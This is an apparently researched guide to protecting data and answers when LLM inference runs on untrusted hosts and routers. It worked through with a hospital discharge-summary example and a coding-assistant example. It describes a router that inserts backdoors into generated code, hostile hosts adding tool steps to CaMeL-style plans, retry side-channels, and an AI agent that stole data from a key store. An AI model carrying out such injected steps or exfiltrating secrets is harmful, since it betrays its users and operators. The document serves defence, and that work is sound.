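Tests show how a program behaves only on the inputs tested, so they can miss a backdoor that a different input would trigger. If only one 64-bit number triggers the backdoor, a million random tests have about a one in 18 trillion chance of finding it.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built an experimental router that weakened the security of code on its way back from the model. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. They also tested the router on 60 repairs to Django, a widely used web framework, choosing bugs where such a change was possible. The repaired code failed a hidden security test in 69% of cases, compared with 10.5% without tampering, and about half of the altered repairs still passed the public tests.

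The customer needs to read security-sensitive code as carefully as if a stranger had sent it. For a small program that only converts files, it may be enough to run it on copies of the files it needs, in an isolated environment with no network connection.

### Asking several hosts

If a task has no easy check, the firm can send it to two or three hosts and compare the answers. This works best for short values such as a deadline, because two models rarely word longer text, such as a letter, the same way. If a hostile host returns a false deadline and another host is honest and correct, their answers will differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have made the same mistake.

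Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of false claims get past both. With ρ = 0.25, the average that the researchers measured for models' written answers, 3.25% do. In the worst case they found, 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false.

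Choosing models from different families helps surprisingly little. In tests that read each model's verdict from its activations, it lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered more than whether the models came from different families.

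Other studies find that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

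A majority vote can even do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Chen (2026) explains in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if every model is wrong on a question, no method of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models all failed the same 17, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%.

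The firm can still use disagreement as a warning and send disputed answers to a lawyer. It can also ask opposite questions, such as whether a deadline falls before 1 July and whether it falls on or after that date. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. This check finds some accidental errors, but a hostile host would keep its false answers consistent.

#### Collusion and exposure

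All these figures describe honest models. Two colluding hosts can agree on any false answer, and the customer may not know they are connected. Several American hosts, for instance, forwarded requests to MiniMax. The customer should ask each host where it runs the model, and shouldn't send both requests through one router, which could alter both answers.

Every extra host is also another place the letter can leak from. Suppose each of three hosts independently has a 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that attackers control at least two, enough to outvote the third, is about 0.1%. But the chance that they control at least one, and can read the letter, is 5.9%, compared with 2% for a single host. Comparing answers from several hosts therefore suits public or well-disguised material. For a confidential letter, the firm would do better to check the host's answer with a small model on its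 own machine, which exposes nothing further.

### When the planning model is on the hostile host

Developers have designed several defences against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for a model in an email, web page or other text that it will read. In the best-known designs, a planning model receives only the user's request and decides which tools to use, and a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes one version, CaMeL, in which the planning model writes a short program that fixes the sequence of steps.

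The separation works well against hidden instructions. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), they can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, but they can't add a tool call. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) states the underlying assumption that planning takes place "in a trusted state".

That assumption is false if the planning model runs on a hostile host. Suppose Marsh's lawyer asks an assistant to read the bank's letter and draft a reply. A correct plan has two steps, and nothing in the letter can change them. But a hostile host can add a third step that emails the case file to a stranger, without hiding anything in the letter, and the firm's software will carry it out as part of the trusted plan. A router between the firm and the host can do the same.

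In tests with Luo and colleagues' experimental router, CaMeL gave too little protection to justify how much less useful it made the assistant. It reduced the attack's success rate from 74.6% to 50.1%, but the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed when not under attack fell from 87.2% to 37.9%.

Part of CaMeL's design still works if it runs on the customer's machine. The software there labels each piece of data with its origin, and a rule can use those labels to forbid sending anything from a case file outside the firm. The planning also has to move off the host so that the host can no longer add a step. The firm can run the planning model locally or, for routine letters, have a programmer write the plan once and use the host only as the quarantined model.

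A quarantined model can still return a bad draft. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that the model's reply may contain encoded data or new instructions for whoever receives it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a separate scan of the final output for suspicious links and instructions, because CaMeL doesn't inspect it. The six checks are therefore still necessary.

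Digital signatures are a better remedy when the router is hostile and the host is honest. In a scheme by Luo and colleagues, the provider signs each tool call, and a small program on the customer's machine refuses any call whose signature doesn't match. In their tests, the scheme rejected every altered call and no genuine ones, and added less than 0.02% to the response time. But providers would have to adopt it, and a hostile host could sign malicious calls. The signature also doesn't cover the surrounding text, so it wouldn't protect the wording of a letter.

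### What rejections and retries reveal

When an answer fails a check, a program will often ask the host to try again. The host then learns that the first answer failed. If the check used data the firm had kept private, each retry reveals something about that data.

Suppose Marsh can pay at most £400 a month. The firm doesn't send this figure to the host, but its gateway rejects any plan that exceeds it. If the host knows that the limit is a multiple of £50 and no more than £3,200, there are 64 possibilities. It can narrow them down by choosing what to propose:

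| Monthly payment proposed | Gateway's reaction | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| £1,600 | Asks again | £50 to £1,550 |
| £800 | Asks again | £50 to £750 |
| £400 | Accepts | £400 to £750 |
| £600 | Asks again | £400 to £550 |
| £500 | Asks again | £400 or £450 |
| £450 | Asks again | £400 |

Accepting a plan ends that request, but the host can continue when the firm next asks about the same client. Six reactions are enough to find the exact limit, which would be useful to a host working for the bank.

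The amount that leaks depends on how many different reactions the host can see. If the gateway allows up to three retries, the host sees zero, one, two or three of them. These four outcomes carry two bits of information, the answers to two yes-or-no questions. If each retry also names which of five checks failed, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 possible outcomes, which can leak about 7.3 bits per request, more than three times as much as plain retries.

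A retry reveals nothing new to the host if the host could have predicted it. The host knows the agreed format, so the gateway can safely retry when a record is incomplete or a date is malformed. The gateway should run these public checks first. If an answer passes them but fails a check against private data, the gateway should send the task to a person or a local model without revealing the failure to the host.

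The firm can also request three answers every time and choose among them locally. The host then sees three requests whether the first answer was good or bad. If one honest answer in ten fails the private checks, and the failures are independent, all three fail only one time in a thousand. But the firm pays for three answers each time.

Other reactions to an answer can reveal just as much. An AI agent normally sends the result of each tool call back to the model, so its next request shows whether it carried out the last call, and a pause before that request may show that a person had to approve the call. Sending requests on a fixed schedule hides the pause. With CKKS encryption, sharing a precise decrypted result can reveal the secret key.

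## Choosing protections for one workload, worked through with numbers

A hospital wants summaries of the 1,000 discharge letters it writes each day. A discharge letter tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what treatment should follow. Suppose the average letter is 1,000 tokens and contains 20 identifiers, such as names, dates and record numbers. If each summary is 300 tokens, the model reads a million tokens a day and writes 300,000.

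### The threat model

The hospital trusts its staff, its local gateway and the machines that hold its patient records. It doesn't trust the network, a router or the inference host, and it assumes that an intruder will eventually get into the host. An intruder who is looking for something else may still copy patient data. The attackers in the Dragos study were after access keys, but the hosts they broke into were also processing real requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. The hospital can replace a stolen password but not a patient's diagnosis, so it should put more effort into preventing leaks than into detecting them.

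A wrong summary can also harm a patient. Suppose a letter contains this:

> Warfarin stopped on 4 May. Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Allergic to penicillin. Repeat kidney blood test in two weeks.

Both drugs prevent blood clots. If the summary leaves out the first sentence, the family doctor may keep prescribing warfarin alongside apixaban, which could cause serious bleeding. A missing allergy, a changed dose or a summary in the wrong patient's record could be just as dangerous. Clumsy wording does little harm. A delay of a few hours does little harm either, because the doctor can read the full letter in the meantime. The hospital can therefore accept a slow service, but not one that exposes patient data or produces inaccurate summaries.

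### Speed and cost of four designs

The simplest design sends pseudonymised letters to an ordinary service. At 98% recall, the gateway would miss at least one identifier in about 330 letters a day. It can reduce that number by first removing the block of personal details at the top of each letter, which a template can put back later. If that block holds 12 of the 20 identifiers, about 150 letters a day would still leak at least one. Even a letter with every identifier removed may identify someone with a rare disease. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, which tested redaction tools at one UK hospital group, did not measure this risk.

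An attested enclave can process the full letters. One card would generate the day's summaries in just under an hour at the 88 tokens per second that OpenPcc reached with an 8-billion-parameter model.

The hospital's average letter is too long for homomorphic encryption on Bel-0. The system's 513-token limit covers prompt and answer together, so a 300-token summary leaves only 213 tokens for the letter, about a fifth of the average. Even if the letters fitted, writing 300,000 tokens in one stream would take about 42 hours at two tokens per second, so the hospital would need two systems to keep up. The January 2026 prototype, at 33 seconds per token, would take about 115 days. De Poorter says Bel-0 suits summarising documents, but the preview uses a shared key, so the hospital couldn't send it real letters.

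The fourth design uses a local model. Cunningham's graphics card ran a 7-billion-parameter model at 39 tokens per second, fast enough to write the summaries in about two hours. If speed falls in proportion to size, a 27-billion-parameter model would take about eight hours and could run overnight.

Hospitals have used local models on real notes. In *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, researchers ran Gemma3-27b, an open model, inside a secure system of Britain's National Health Service. The model identified self-harm and its timing at least as well as a smaller model trained for the task. A Japanese hospital ran a local model on unredacted notes for *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes*. Neither study tested summaries, so the hospital in this example still has to test the model on its own letters.

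| Design | Time to write the day's summaries in one stream | Daily cost of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised text, ordinary service | 50 minutes at 100 tokens per second | $4.40 at example prices |
| Attested enclave | 57 minutes | $4.40 to $4.70 at example prices |
| Homomorphic encryption | 42 hours | $107 |
| Local model | 2 hours (7 billion parameters) or 8 hours (27 billion) | $6.35 for the machine |

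The example prices are $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. Real prices vary by model and host, so the hospital should redo the calculation with its own quotes, adding the input price to 0.3 times the output price. The higher enclave figure allows for the 7% slowdown that OpenPcc measured, although Cohere charges nothing extra for its protected hardware. The encrypted figure uses Belfort's estimate of 2,800 tokens per dollar for the shared service it plans for 2027.

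The local figure spreads the price of NVIDIA's DGX Spark over three years and leaves out electricity and upkeep. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* gives that price as $6,950. The DGX Spark may be faster or slower than Cunningham's card. Still, the ordinary, enclave and local designs differ by a few dollars a day, so the choice between them should depend on security and the quality of the summaries.

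### The designs against the threats

The table assumes that the hospital uses each design carefully. The gateway removes the block of personal details before it pseudonymises a letter, checks the enclave's report before sending anything, and holds its own key for homomorphic encryption.

| Threat | Pseudonymised text, ordinary service | Attested enclave | Homomorphic encryption | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
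| Curious host | Partly prevents: about 150 letters a day keep an identifier | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Malicious host | Partly prevents reading, leaves altered answers open | Prevents most attacks, leaves physical attacks on the memory open | Prevents reading, leaves altered answers open | Prevents |
| Breached host | Same as for a malicious host | Prevents, unless the intruder gets inside the enclave | Prevents reading, leaves altered answers open | Prevents, but leaves a breach of the hospital itself open |
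| Network observer | Prevents reading, leaves size and timing open | Prevents reading, leaves size and timing open | Prevents reading, leaves size and timing open | Prevents |
| Model substitution | Detects some cases through audits | Detects before sending, if the report covers the weights | Leaves open | Prevents, if the hospital checks the model file |
| False summary | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |

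No design prevents a false summary, because the right model running on an honest host can still leave out the warfarin, so the hospital has to catch such errors itself.

Some public bodies have less choice. In July 2026, Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office told government staff not to enter personal data into external or public AI platforms.

### The chosen combination

If the local model summarises the letters well enough, the hospital should use it for all of them. But suppose a trial shows that it does well on 800 letters a day and leaves too much out of the 200 longest. The gateway can pseudonymise those 200 and send them to a larger model in an attested enclave. About 30 of them a day would still contain an identifier, or more if long letters contain more names and dates. An outsider could read those details only if the enclave also failed. Enclaves do fail, as NEAR AI's breach showed,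 so it is worth pseudonymising the letters first.

A letter then moves through the system like this:

1. A hospital doctor signs the letter, and the records system passes it to the gateway over the hospital's own network.
2. The gateway removes the block of personal details. It sends a short letter to the local model, and its summary rejoins the process at step 6.
3. In a long letter, the gateway replaces the remaining identifiers, shifts all the dates by the same number of days and stores the mapping.
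4. The gateway requests a fresh attestation report, compares the code and weights with its approved list, and encrypts the letter to the enclave's key.
5. The enclave returns the whole summary at once, without streaming.
6. The gateway runs the output checks, restores any details it replaced, and adds the drug changes and allergies directly from the hospital's records.
7. The doctor who wrote the letter reviews the summary, and the records system sends both to the family doctor.

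Step 6 protects against the warfarin error because the model never has to write the drug list. The gateway should also remove from the model's text any drug or dose that contradicts the list.

The hospital keeps the keys to the mapping and to the gateway's logs in a key store that only the gateway can use. The gateway also holds the host service's access key, which has a low spending limit in case somebody steals it. The enclave's private key stays in the enclave.

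| What fails | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| Attestation | Sends nothing, gives the letter to the local model and alerts the security team |
| Size or format of the answer | Asks the host once more |
| Comparison with the letter or records | Gives the letter to the local model without telling the host |
| Doctor's review | Lets the doctor correct the summary or send the letter without one |
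| No answer within ten minutes | Gives the letter to the local model |
| A canary token raises an alarm | Stops all traffic to the host |

### What the doctor's review costs

The doctor who wrote the letter already knows the patient and can usually review the summary without rereading the letter. A 300-token summary is about 225 words and takes about a minute to read. At 1,000 letters a day, review takes about 17 hours, or $1,000 at $60 an hour, far more than the inference costs. A doctor who didn't know the patient would also have to read the letter, which would raise the total to about 67 hours a day.

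Corrections take more time. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI's. They partly trusted another 11.6% of the AI's summaries and rejected 3.1%. At those rates, doctors would reject 31 summaries a day and have doubts about 116 more. Shortening a finished letter is probably easier than summarising a whole hospital stay, so the real numbers may be lower. The AI's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete, so reviewers should look especially for omissions.

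Some editing is a matter of taste. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians.

The hospital shouldn't count on AI drafts to save time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each discharge summary 59 seconds sooner on average than those who started from scratch, but the uncertainty range runs from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. Over 1,000 summaries, that would mean between about 42 hours saved and 9 hours lost. AI drafts made discharge referrals slower to write.

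Doctors who approve hundreds of good summaries may also stop reading carefully. The gateway can measure this by occasionally showing a summary with a deliberate error, such as a missing blood test, and restoring the correct version after the doctor responds. If doctors catch 90% of the 31 bad summaries each day, about three would still reach family doctors.

### Canary tokens in ordinary traffic

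The checks so far can't show whether someone at the host is reading the letters, so the hospital should routinely plant canary tokens. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, part of an AI governance framework for the finance industry, recommends them for queries to outside models.

Suppose the gateway sends one request to the enclave every six minutes, day and night, or 240 a day. Real letters make up 200 of these requests, and letters about invented patients fill the other 40. Each invented letter contains a unique login for an empty account, and the gateway discards its summary. The steady schedule also hides how busy the hospital is, but some real letters have to wait until the next morning.

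If an intruder copies one request in ten and tries half of the copied logins, each canary has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. Sixty canaries give a 95% chance of at least one alarm by the sampling formula, and the gateway sends that many in a day and a half. In the largest breach Dragos found, the attackers instead took everything during short windows. If the gateway places its canaries at random among the ten requests it sends each hour, a one-hour window has about an 84% chance of containing at least one canary.

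The invented letters mustn't stand out. The gateway strips passwords from real letters, so a host could learn that any letter containing one is invented. To prevent this, the gateway can add worthless login details to the real letters too, and remove them from the summaries.

Canary accounts have to stay active for months because intruders also steal old prompts. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the outsider who downloaded Together AI's stored samples got five of the researchers' decoy credentials. Most of those samples were at least four months old when the company disclosed the leak. A lack of alarms is weak evidence that no prompts were stolen, since an intruder who only wants diagnoses would never try the logins.

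### Daily operation

The hospital pins its provider, so the gateway accepts only one named company, model version and enclave fingerprint. The gateway connects directly, so no router can send the letters elsewhere. A customer who needs a router should follow Dragos's advice to choose the hosts, avoid reseller marketplaces and test whether the privacy settings change where requests go.

The gateway handles one request every six minutes, so it has ample time to get a new attestation report for each one, even if a report takes two seconds, as it did with OpenPcc. It should keep the reports in case auditors need them after a breach. When a provider fixes a flaw, the hospital approves the new fingerprint and blocks the old one.

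Every month, a second doctor should compare a random sample of approved summaries with the full letters. If a sample of 60 contains no serious error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. But even 1% would mean ten seriously wrong summaries a day, so a sample of 300 is more useful. Checking 300 summaries at four minutes each takes 20 hours. The hospital should also mark up some letters by hand to find out how many identifiers the detector misses.

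If the host stops responding, the local model takes over the 200 long letters, which adds less than two hours. Doctors may have to correct more of those summaries or leave them out. If the local machine breaks, the hospital shouldn't send all 1,000 letters to the enclave, because that would raise the number sent with a leftover identifier from 30 to about 150 a day. The short letters can go out without summaries until someone repairs the machine.

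### After a leak

When somebody uses a canary login or the host reports a breach, the gateway stops sending letters and the hospital revokes its access key. Staff then search the prompts and answers for other secrets and replace any they find.

Next, the hospital has to find out which patients are affected. The gateway therefore needs an encrypted log of every letter as it was sent, including anything the detector missed. If a hospital had sent 200 letters to NEAR AI on 8 November, when the intruder could read requests, it would have had to check them all and would probably have found a real identifier in about 30. Without a log, it couldn't have known which patients to warn. The log would also be valuable to an attacker, so the hospital should delete entries after a fixed period, such as six months.

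The hospital can't wait for the host to finish investigating. Under EU and UK law, it generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, while Notion needed six days to get the final dataset from Fireworks.

### How a coding assistant changes the choice

A coding assistant's prompts contain source code and sometimes working passwords, and a developer's machine may run the assistant's answers within seconds. Security Arsenal describes a decoy inference server that a researcher put on the internet. Others found it, labelled it with the names of popular models and listed it as a free service. It then received a real coding session, including the conversation, a list of files and every tool the assistant could use. The researcher did nothing with the tools, but a hostile operator could have sent back commands.

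| | Hospital summaries | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | A patient's history leaks, or a patient gets the wrong treatment | An attacker gets a working key or runs a command |
| What to hide | Names, dates and other personal details | Passwords, keys and private links |
| Where to run the model | Locally for most letters | Locally if the model is good enough, otherwise with a pinned provider |
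| Main check on the answer | A doctor reads every summary | Software limits what each command can do |
| Canary tokens | Logins in letters about invented patients | Fake keys in the code and fake tools |
| First step after a leak | Find the affected patients | Replace the exposed keys |

Pseudonymisation is less useful here, because changing the names of functions and files can break the code. Passwords and keys are easier to replace. The assistant needs to know that the program connects to a database, but it doesn't need the password. A tool on the developer's machine can fetch the password when the program runs, and remove it from the output before the assistant sends the output to the host. McDaniel recommends also blocking secrets on the laptop, before they enter a prompt. Even simple filters can catch keys with a known format.

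Keys should also expire quickly. The thieves in the Dragos study tested some within hours, so a key that lasted 30 minutes would often have been useless to them. Short-lived keys wouldn't stop every attack, though. McDaniel cites a case Microsoft observed in which an AI agent went from searching public code to stealing data from a company's key store in about five minutes. A company therefore needs software that revokes a key as soon as an alarm goes off. It can also watch its access logs for `artex-agent` and `artex-judge-r121`, names that Constantin reports belong to ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that one of the attackers used.

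The most important change is to limit what the assistant can do. Coding agents blocked none of the malicious tool calls in Fu and colleagues' tests, so the limits have to come from other software. The company should run the assistant's commands in an isolated environment that holds only one project and can reach only a short list of approved internet addresses. A developer should read the changes before they go into the finished product.

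Canary tokens can warn the company when its assistant looks for things it doesn't need. Thinkst (2026) offers a fake tool that raises an alarm when an agent calls it. The assistant has no legitimate reason to use this tool, so an alarm could mean that the host, a router or a hidden instruction in a file has taken control of the assistant. The company should then stop the session, replace every key the assistant could reach, and inspect the code it has changed.
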